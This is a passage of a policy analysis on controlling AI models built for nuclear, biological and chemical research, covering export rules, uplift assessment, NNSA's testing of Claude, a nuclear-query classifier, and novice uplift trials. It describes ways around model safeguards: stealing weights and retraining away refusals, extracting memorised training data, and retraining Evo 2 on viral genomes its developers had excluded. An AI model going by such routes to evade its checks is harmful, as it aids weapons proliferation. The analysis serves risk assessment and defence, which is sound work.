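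The table shows the outcome of four hypothetical cases for each project, assuming that the models contain unpublished controlled information but nothing classified, and that the Prometheus reactor tool contains none of SHINE's recycling data.

| User | SHINE's recycling model | Prometheus reactor tool |
|---|---|---|
| US engineer at a partner company | No export | No export |
| British postdoc in the United States, without a green card | Specific authorisation first | Generally authorised, with a report to DOE within 30 days |
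| Power company in India | Specific authorisation, which DOE would probably refuse | Specific authorisation, unless DOE approves a version limited to the safety of existing reactors |
| Anyone on the internet | Do not publish | Publish only the parts that are already public or come from fundamental research |

The US engineer can use both models, but she can't show SHINE's results to a colleague at a conference in Delhi. The British postdoc's access requires an application, even though Britain is one of America's closest nuclear allies and has reprocessed fuel for decades. Those facts would help the application. If she had a green card, she could start at once.

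When deciding whether to authorise sharing the recycling model with the Indian company, DOE has to consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's commitments. India has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty. DOE might view the company's request differently if it concerned a reactor already under international inspection. The company could receive advice based entirely on published papers without authorisation, provided the supplier adds no analysis of its own.

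Prometheus could avoid most of these problems by keeping SHINE's data out of the shared model. The team could train a separate set of weights on that data, as a weapons laboratory might do with classified records, and give only Americans and permanent residents access to those weights. Someone should also test the shared model with questions about separating plutonium, in case information about recycling has reached it by another route.

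The same steps apply to the Chinese student. If the casting model contains only ordinary industrial records, Part 810 doesn't apply to it, and the team checks Commerce's rules. If the model includes records of coolant pump casings, the foundry can remove details from her thesis, and the model isn't public, the project needs specific authorisation before she uses it because China isn't on the approved list. This applies even though she never leaves the United States.

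### The complaint about delay

Nuclear companies have complained for years that DOE takes too long to decide, while Russian, French or Korean competitors are ready to sign. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that DOE had not consistently met its own time targets for these reviews between 2008 and 2013. Small firms told DOE that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help. Delay hurts AI projects more than most, because by the time approval arrives, a model can be out of date and a nine-month Genesis award may be nearly over.

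The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, responded with a 30-day target, which the House Republican Policy Committee's *Advancing Nuclear Technologies* summarises as starting from a complete application. PolicyRisk's *President Orders Mini-Nukes for Bases to Outpace Rivals* adds that the 30 days exclude time DOE spends waiting for the State Department to agree or for a foreign government to give its assurances.

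The exception could cover most of the wait. If DOE took 30 days, the State Department 90 and the foreign government 120, one after the other, the exporter would wait eight months even though DOE had met its target. DOE suggests that applicants ask their foreign customers to press their governments, because DOE has no control over how quickly those governments answer.

Nonproliferation specialists reply that the slow parts are needed, because a foreign government's promise not to misuse or resell technology is one of the few protections that lasts after the export. They also point to India, which separated the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from fuel irradiated in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Some of India's reprocessing engineers had trained in the United States. Those exports looked harmless when officials approved them. Congress tightened the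 law in 1978.

Each side is right about a different technology. Sharing a reactor surrogate model with a country that has good inspections gives a would-be bomb maker little help, and a long delay mostly benefits a competitor. A model that designs separation plants could shorten one of the hardest steps to a plutonium bomb, and it has few legitimate foreign buyers, so delay does much less harm. The rule already distinguishes between these two kinds of model. DOE would do better to speed up reactor cases than to shorten every review by the same amount.

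DOE could also save time by publishing a written interpretation of Part 810 that settles for all teams whether a hosted model's answers count as assistance and how much controlled training data makes a model controlled. Anyone can request an interpretation from DOE's General Counsel. It normally takes 30 days and, unlike informal advice from NNSA staff, binds the department. Until DOE publishes one on these questions, a team with a reprocessing or enrichment model should request its own before giving any foreign national an account.

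## Judging what a model trained on weapons data could give a proliferator

A reviewer has to estimate a model's uplift, meaning how much faster or better someone trying to build a bomb would do with the model than with textbooks, commercial software and published data. This is a separate question from who may legally receive the model. Most Genesis models would provide almost no uplift. The difficult cases are models that the weapons laboratories train on records no university or company has.

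### Stockpile stewardship and its use of AI

Through stockpile stewardship, NNSA judges ageing weapons without test explosions. Plutonium ages, plastics and adhesives break down, and a replacement part rarely matches the original exactly. To work out whether such changes matter, scientists use records of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the country carried out up to 1992, along with simulations and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Scientific American reported that giant X-ray machines at one Los Alamos facility film mock weapon materials as they implode. Every year the laboratory directors assess each type of weapon, and the President receives a judgement on whether the country needs to test again.

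The system depends on validation, which means comparing a simulation's predictions with the results of real experiments. Many countries have physicists who could write a simulation of a nuclear explosion, but very few have the test records they would need to find its errors.

AI saves some computing time. If one simulation takes a day, simulating 10,000 small variations of an ageing part one after another would take 27 years. A scientist could instead run 300, train a surrogate model on the results, and use it to estimate the other 9,700 in minutes, with some loss of accuracy. Language models can also search the classified archive for old tests relevant to a new problem.

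The Department of Energy (DOE) also wants AI agents to connect design with production, because the two happen at different sites. Its list of challenges describes agents that turn requirements into simulation set-ups, choose the most informative experiments and help judge whether a factory could make the result. DOE expects AI to cut the time needed to develop weapon components from years to months. Under another challenge, software would "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" in days instead of months. If the models save American designers that much time, a reviewer needs a good reason to think they would save a foreign designer less.

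NNSA's best public evidence of such savings is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. NNSA (2026) announced it on 24 June and called it the first tangible demonstration of the Platform. Engineers designed it with AI and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, and made it with industrial 3D printing. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA called both flights successful and claimed that development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing.

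The announcement gives no costs, dates or description of the traditional project used for comparison. It also doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing, which alone can save a lot of time on a one-off vehicle. So Aires Tide is good evidence that the laboratories can design and fly a vehicle this way, but weak evidence of how much the method saves. Besides a model, the project needed three laboratories, a factory in Kansas City and two very large computers, and a foreign programme that stole only the model would have to supply the rest itself.

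### Four routes from a model to a weapon programme

#### Theft of the model

Someone who steals the weights can question the model without anyone logging the questions, limiting their number or withholding answers, and can retrain it to remove any refusals. Theft therefore makes every other route easier. RAND's proposed security levels for weights describe the defences, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a classified network will always be secure, given the flaws an AI model found during the tests Finley reported.

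Surrogate models are also small. One might take up a few megabytes, compared with the 806 megabytes that Wen Ho Lee copied. But a file of weights can be hard to use without documentation, because the thief has to know what each input stands for, its units, and where the model stops being reliable. A laboratory would do well to guard the documentation as carefully as the weights and to store the two separately.

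#### Training data that comes back in the answers

*Beyond Disclosure* (November 2026) reports that researchers increasingly see memorising particular passages as a basic property of large models rather than a fault in training. Rare sequences, duplicated examples and larger model size can all increase measured memorisation. A weapons archive is likely to contain both rare and duplicated text, such as a measurement from a single unrepeatable test and a table copied into forty reports.

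Memorisation is hard to measure because a model that reproduces a sentence may have guessed it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared text a model had trained on with similar text it could not have seen. For short endings of Wikipedia passages, one open model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork. In tests on books, a larger model showed signs of having memorised passages that no realistic number of questions would bring out, so failing to extract a secret is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised it.

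*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. In an archive of ten million sequences, that would be 10,000 to one million. The estimates are averages for particular models and datasets, and no published figure for weapons records has turned up.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. According to *Position* (2026), tests of whether a given text was in the training data barely beat guessing on one family of language models. This is partly because those models were trained on an enormous amount of text, with each passage used about once. Apparent memorisation after a single exposure was often a model reconstructing text that followed a template. But a weapons laboratory might train an existing model further on a small archive, going through the same pages many times, and these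 results provide little evidence about that case.

Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, studied something closer to that case. They further trained four DNA models, ranging from about 13 million to 7 billion parameters, on genetic data that contained planted sequences. All four measurably memorised data, but different tests detected it in different models, so a laboratory that runs only one test can easily underestimate how much a model has memorised. Removing duplicates before training takes little effort and, in earlier work on ordinary text, cut memorised output about tenfold, though nobody had yet evaluated it on genetic data.

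NNSA has had notice of the general problem since at least 2019, when it sponsored a Sandia talk, *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, with a subtitle describing machine learning as "a leaky black box".

#### Validated physics that quotes nothing

A surrogate model can give a proliferator more than a stolen report would, even if it reproduces no secret documents. Unlike a report of past experiments, a good surrogate can estimate the results of experiments that nobody has run, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on.

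It is less clear what memorisation means for such models. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested 14 language models on 118 scientific tasks. Given only a description of the variables, all 14 models recalled the published formula in 11 tasks, and none did in 46. When the models then worked from data, they recovered the complete law in 0% to 42% of tasks, and GPT-6 recovered the most. GPT-6 also reached 39% on the 46 tasks where no model had recalled the formula, so it was apparently working some laws out. That is another reason to cap the number of questions outsiders may put to a surrogate, since they might work out a secret formula from its answers.

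The same study distinguishes fitting the data well from finding the true mechanism. Scientists care about that difference, but a weapon maker may be satisfied with accurate predictions even if the model has the mechanism wrong.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) makes a related point about models that predict the forces between atoms. Testers have no way to find out what these models have memorised that is as direct as asking a language model for a fact. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that what current materials models learn about the structure of materials depends mostly on their training data. If weapons surrogates behave similarly, the best early clue to their danger is the range of materials and conditions in the training data. A surrogate may be excellent inside that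 range and fail without warning outside it, so it would be less useful to a thief who doesn't know the range.

#### Advice to someone without experience

Weapons work also depends on skills that people learn from colleagues and rarely write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that countries could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if those skills died out. A chatbot trained on eight decades of laboratory records could give a proliferator some of the help that an experienced colleague would. It could answer follow-up questions, point out an error in a plan or warn that an approach had already failed. Internal records often describe failures, which published papers seldom report.

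Hostile users already turn to commercial models for military help. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, described a September report by Anthropic on such use of American AI services despite their safeguards. Missile work is very different from warhead design, and evidence that someone used a tool doesn't establish how much it helped. Still, the report fits the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that concentrating on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from the AI that armed forces were already using for surveillance and targeting.

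### Is material or knowledge the barrier?

Sceptics of nuclear uplift say that the hard part of making a bomb is getting plutonium or enriched uranium, and that a model can't supply either. Evidence from past programmes supports this view. By the usual estimates, the Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its budget producing material and about 4% at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Iraq employed thousands of people on its programme in the 1980s and never produced enough material for a single weapon.

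They also cite the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The National Security Archive reports the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. According to interviews that the Archive summarised in 2003, the device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb if built and tested.

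In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo, Fulton told colleagues that the three had worked only part-time and that the result had serious implications for export controls. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced his own paper design from public information. The government classified the design, according to Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*.

These cases show that novices could get a long way on paper half a century ago, without AI. They don't show that the novices could have built a working weapon, because nobody tried to build one. The Livermore physicists also had help that a government without test records would lack. Participants later said they could describe an experiment they wanted to run, and the laboratory's weapons staff would calculate the result. Experts with access to real test data then judged the finished design. A validated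 surrogate model could do part of both jobs, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model trained on weapons data than about an ordinary chatbot.

The opposing side argues that good data shortens weapons development and prevents failed tests. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, though the country had reportedly told China to expect about four. Better predictions might have prevented that failure. They might also help a government build a weapon without testing it, which would remove one of the clearest signals that a country has one.

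*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) discusses another sceptical argument, that AI models can't go beyond known science. This is a reasonable point about a model trained on textbooks, but for a model trained at Los Alamos, known science includes things the rest of the world doesn't know.

The two sides mostly have different actors in mind.

| Actor | Its main obstacle | Value of a model of how weapons behave | Value of a model for producing material |
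|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | Getting material at all | Almost none without material | Little, because it has no industrial plant |
| State starting a programme | Years of enrichment or reprocessing | Small at first | Possibly large |
| State with material but few or no tests | Confidence that a design works | Large | Small |
| Established nuclear power | Changing its designs without testing | Moderate, perhaps large | Small |

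Suppose a new programme needs eight years to produce material and three to design a weapon, and does both at the same time. A model that halves the design time wouldn't give the programme a weapon any sooner, but it would save 18 months for a state that already has the material. A model that cuts two years from producing material would save the new programme two years. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever one task has to wait for another.

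Fissile material is the barrier for terrorist groups and for a new state programme in its early years. A model that designs separation or enrichment plants is still a risk in these cases, because it helps a proliferator get the material. For states that already hold material, the people worried about validated data have the better argument. Several countries without weapons are in this position, with large civilian stocks of plutonium or the plants to make more.

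### How NNSA tests commercial models

Companies don't have the secret archive, but their models could still combine public facts in a dangerous way. NNSA began its top secret test of Claude in April 2024 with the Claude 3 Sonnet model, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost noted at the time that Anthropic had disclosed no findings.

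After a year of these tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that people without clearances could use it. Anthropic turned the list into an automatic classifier for Claude's conversations, which it announced in August 2025. The classifier addresses the problem, described in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), that a genuine nuclear researcher and a would-be bomb maker can ask similar questions.

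The two organisations couldn't test the classifier on real material because they had to protect NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

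These percentages imply that, if every error was a missed weapons query, weapons queries made up nearly three-quarters of the test set. Of the 300 prompts, about 219 would be weapons queries and about 81 would be harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the weapons queries. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

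That uncertainty matters because real attempts to get weapons help, like insider threats, are rare. If a million conversations about nuclear subjects included 100 such attempts, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with about 95 of the attempts.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic, flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic says that another tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. It also reports that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own testers, who did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the artificial test, although professional testers may phrase things more plainly than a careful spy would.

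Critics doubt how much such exercises prove. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI used in defence should meet assurance standards tied to established risk thresholds, like those nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticised "vague claims of capabilities" for replacing proven methods of evaluation. Her complaint was about military AI in general, but it also applies to a classifier whose test set outsiders cannot see. If a commercial model never learned anything dangerous, even weak questions from NNSA would produce a clean result, which would not show whether the same questions could expose a model that had.

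Anthropic replies that nuclear information is too sensitive for a private company to assess alone, and that models are becoming more capable, so safeguards should be in place before the danger arises. It offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The classifier seems a sensible filter for public chatbots. It is of little help with the weapons laboratories' own models, because their legitimate users routinely ask about weapons.

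### Why outsiders can't check the results

An ordinary scientific claim gains credibility when other people repeat the experiment. But NNSA can't publish its best questions, because they would show which details it considers most valuable, or the correct answers, because those may be Restricted Data. Even publishing scores can do harm, because announcing that one chatbot had failed and another had passed would tell proliferators which one to use.

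The Nth Country Experiment shows how long this secrecy can last. The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, nearly three decades after the experiment ended, but removed large parts. The bibliography was among them, according to the National Security Archive. The physicists used only unclassified publications, but a list of the useful ones would save a reader much searching.

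Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists has criticised Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarks of advanced AI, because no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are themselves such centres, so to keep assessments independent the department would have to exclude any laboratory that had built or tested the model.

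In 2006 JASON, a group of academic scientists with security clearances, reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long plutonium parts last, and an unclassified summary followed. A similar group could review NNSA's AI tests and publish a short opinion on whether the methods were sound. NNSA could also publish how many specialists took part, how many hours they spent, and how often their questions succeeded against a deliberately weakened model whose contents they knew. None of this would reveal weapon details. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but that is easier than trusting an agency's assessment of its own work.

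### Assessing one surrogate model

Suppose the weapons laboratory has finished its surrogate model of how large metal castings cool, and the foundry wants to use it. A reviewer with the right clearance could assess how much the model would help a proliferator as follows, leaving aside whether the weights are legally Restricted Data and whether Part 810 applies.

1. Write down what the model predicts and for which alloys, shapes and temperatures. The reviewer should take this from the training records, because a team's description of its own model tends to cover only the intended use.

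2. Find the best alternative that an outsider could already get. Here it is commercial casting software and published data. Comparing the model with no tool at all would exaggerate the uplift.

3. Measure what the weapon records contribute. The team trains a second model on the commercial records alone, and the reviewer compares the errors of all three tools. The figures below are invented.

| Tool | Error on ordinary castings | Error on shapes like weapon parts |
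|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 6% | 12% |
| Model trained on commercial records | 3% | 9% |
| Model trained on all the records | 3% | 2% |

4. Check each route to harm separately. For theft, the reviewer asks who can copy the weights and the documentation. For memorised data, specialists run several different tests and treat a failure to find anything as weak evidence. For encoded physics, the last column of the table gives the answer. If a chatbot comes with the model, they also test whether it can coach a beginner through problems the surrogate alone wouldn't solve.

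5. Convert the gain into time for a named actor. Suppose a foreign programme would need 12 trial castings with commercial software and only four with the full model, at six weeks each. A state that has material and is waiting for good castings would save 48 weeks. A group with no material would save nothing, and so would a state whose castings will be ready long before its material is.

6. Give the file to a second reviewer from another laboratory, who should try to show that the estimate is too low. If the two disagree, the file should record both estimates and the reason for the difference. An average would hide the disagreement from the official who has to decide.

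7. Write the finding in a form that an official can use, with the actor, the time saved and the reviewer's confidence. In this case, the weapon records make no difference on ordinary castings and a large one on shapes like weapon parts. The foundry would lose nothing by taking the model trained on commercial records, and the laboratory can keep the full model on its classified computers.

8. List the changes that would reopen the assessment, such as new training data, a wider range of alloys, a link to a chatbot, or better commercial software. The last could lower the estimate, because a model gives less uplift once anyone can buy a tool that is nearly as good.

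## Testing biology and chemistry models for misuse

Biological and chemical weapons have no material barrier as strong as the need for plutonium or enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Microbes reproduce, many hazardous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and universities worldwide own the equipment. An attacker's lack of skill is therefore a more important obstacle, and a model might make up for some of it.

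### The Genesis work that raises the question

Several of the 33 Genesis challenges involve biology. The Department of Energy wants models that predict from genes and proteins how cells, and eventually whole organisms, behave. It also wants to design microbes that make fuels or extract metals from waste, and to halve the time it takes to bring a drug to patients. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its own branch of the programme, the Bio Genesis Mission. In the White House announcement of July 2026, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, promised "responsible stewardship" but gave no details.

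The chemistry work is harder to sort by risk. Tens of thousands of chemicals in commercial use have little human safety data, and under the challenge on chronic disease, automated laboratories would test common ones for their effects on the body. Regulators need those results, but someone looking for a poison could use them too. Open Molecules 2025, a collection from Berkeley Lab and Meta, holds more than 100 million simulated arrangements of atoms but no data on their effects on people. Reviewers should therefore focus more on whether a collection links chemical structures to harm than on its size.

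Automated laboratories raise a separate concern because robots do the handling. If a beginner's main obstacle is a lack of manual skill, a model connected to such a laboratory could remove it. The human approval that DOE wants for an agent's riskiest actions therefore matters even more in these laboratories.

Most Genesis models need very little of this attention. A model that finds enzymes for recovering nickel from mine waste probably needs a short written check and no trial.

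### Models that advise and models that design

General language models, like those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Design models use biological or chemical data to propose new DNA sequences, proteins or molecules. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses worked. It adds that no published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

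The best-known warning about design models came in 2022, when researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported using a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules to search for them. Within six hours it had generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules nobody had described before. The researchers made none of these molecules, and one predicted to be toxic may be harmless or impossible to make. The episode is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that generating such a list doesn't require a frontier model.

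The two kinds of model need different tests.

| | General language model | Biological or chemical design model |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Explanations, plans, troubleshooting | A sequence or a molecule |
| Who probably gains most | Someone with a little training | A specialist with a laboratory |
| Can it refuse a request? | Yes, if the developer trains it to | Usually not, because it has no representation of the user's purpose |
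| Main comparison | People with the model against people without it | The model's designs against those from public tools |
| Main difficulty | Finding enough participants | Checking a dangerous design without making it |

Tests that suit one kind of model can mislead when used on the other. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were. They also warn that simple statistics, such as sequence length, can solve some benchmarks for sequence models, so a high score on one of those may be little evidence that a model has learned biology.

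Agents combine both kinds of model, since a language model can call a design model and then write instructions for a robot. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts from an OpenAI model. Testing only the language model would miss these combined abilities, so DOE should test an agent with all the tools it can use.

### The test, from harm to retest

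The clearest published example of the full procedure comes from Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

They began by defining the harm. For three of the four kinds of weapon, it was an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties, and for nuclear weapons, it was the theft and transfer of material. They also listed which stages of the work counted, from getting materials to avoiding capture. Without a definition like this, two teams can test the same model for "biological risk" and measure different things.

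Then they chose the actor, a person with some technical education but no real expertise. For biology, this meant someone who had taken at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. The result applies only to people with that kind of background. A government laboratory would need a separate test with experienced scientists.

The baseline was what such people could do with an ordinary search engine. The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants in three groups. One group planned without the model and revised its plans with it the next day, another never had the model, and the third had it from the start. This design measures the model's effect on starting a plan separately from its effect on improving one, and sometimes one effect was positive and the other negative.

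To measure the model's contribution, 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Each plan got four to six assessments. Nobody carried out any plan, so the scores are informed guesses about what would have happened.

The team set its threshold before seeing any scores. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring range. The first condition guards against chance results, and the second keeps trivial gains in very large trials from counting. Only the improvement in radiological plans met the threshold, and biological plans showed the least uplift. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, so a model can evidently explain a subject well without making its users' plans much better.

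Amazon then added safeguards by training the model on examples of the misuse it had found and updating the filter that screens conversations. When the team retested the model, it no longer crossed the threshold. That is encouraging, but Amazon's staff and a contractor did the testing, and a retest with familiar scenarios tends to make a fix aimed at those scenarios look more effective than it is. A stronger retest would use new scenarios from people who hadn't seen the safeguards.

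A Genesis team could follow the same order on a smaller scale. Suppose the chronic-disease work produces a model that predicts how toxic an industrial chemical is. The harm to test for is that the model could help someone choose a poison. The actor is a trained chemist, because a beginner couldn't make most of the candidates. The baseline is free toxicity software, and the team decides in advance to restrict the model if it ranks known toxic agents at least ten percentage points more accurately.

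A specialist with a clearance runs the free software and the new model on a set of agents that the team never sees. The free software puts 70% of the pairs in the right order, and the new model 86%. (These figures are invented.) The team then lets outside users ask only about chemicals on a fixed list of products already on the market. The specialist tests again and also measures how much less useful the model has become to toxicologists, who will press for exemptions if it becomes useless. As with NNSA's nuclear tests, the detailed scores should stay out of the public report.

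### What happened when beginners went into a laboratory

Written plans leave out the hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do complex work in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

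For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Their only training was in safety and how to use a language model, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

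Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model because the numbers were small. They estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, their estimate was only about 1.3. Cubing 1.4 to get 2.7 for the sequence would be wrong, because it treats success in one task as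 unrelated to success in the next.

The trial was less able to detect an effect than its size suggests because so few people finished the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to do so. At the lower rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless, but it does make a huge effect unlikely.

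Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn by reading. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences, and beginners had no way to notice.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where experts had also been tested. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

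| Study | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people in the biology groups | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |

An earlier trial by Anthropic shows that results depend heavily on the task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reported that people using its best model at the time scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group. The Institute found no comparable trial by the six other developers it examined.

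These findings are consistent if models help most with finding and organising information, and less with hands-on laboratory work. That would be reassuring only while laboratory work remains difficult. According to one analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the field already exaggerates this barrier. Automated laboratories could lower it further.

### What developers report about 2026 models

The models in the Boston trial are now more than a year old. For newer models, the main evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with them. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. "CB-2" concerns novel weapons, and whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

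In its June 2026 card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July, Anthropic also classified Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In the card for the smaller Sonnet 5, it considered that model's help limited, with some uncertainty.

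A classification like CB-1 is partly a precaution, because Anthropic treats a model as dangerous when it can't confidently rule the danger out. That is a lower standard than showing in a trial that people succeed more often with its help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, called for new CB-2 tests, larger trials with people, and independent assessments. According to a third-party summary by hugobowne (*Section 2*), Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgement, partly because the best models now get top marks on many tests.

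Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry, its rating for models that could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model refuses hostile prompts, including biological ones. OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that was not used in training the model. Astra refused at high rates even without the additional filters that protect the public service. The tests don't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals or stole the weights.

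The Boston trial is still the better guide to what an untrained person could achieve in the lab in mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to what a competent team could achieve with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of the same question, testing how GPT-4o, a model that could see and speak, would help experts and novices with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells. The design was good because a model that can see a person's hands might provide some of the help that the Boston participants got from videos. No full results appear to have been published, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. DOE would learn more by repeating the study with a current model and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

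### Safeguards, and how well they hold

#### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, so the released model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. But Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained Evo 2 on human viruses, which gave it a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. In a separate test, the protein model ESM3 reproduced known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts, although its developers had removed such proteins from its training data.

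Excluding the data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. Exclusion works better for a model that DOE hosts itself, because users without the weights can't retrain the model unless DOE offers that service. It also hinders research, because vaccine researchers and teams working on the Genesis challenge to detect biological threats need models that work well on human viruses. As with classified or export-controlled records, the sensible arrangement is a separate model for the few people who need the data.

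DOE plans to combine 70 years of scattered biological data in one platform, and it has to separate out the hazardous records first.

#### Tiers for biological data

Some researchers want to sort biological data systematically, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists two papers from early 2026 on governing such data in AI. The basic proposal resembles the biosafety levels that laboratories use for microbes. Most data would stay open, with tighter controls on the small part from which a model could learn what makes a pathogen more dangerous, such as measurements of how particular changes affect its spread.

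These tiers remain a proposal, so there is no record of how well they work. They can do little about data already in public databases. They would be most useful for new measurements, and DOE is unusually well placed to apply them because its own automated laboratories will produce many of those measurements. It could assign a tier to each experiment before it begins.

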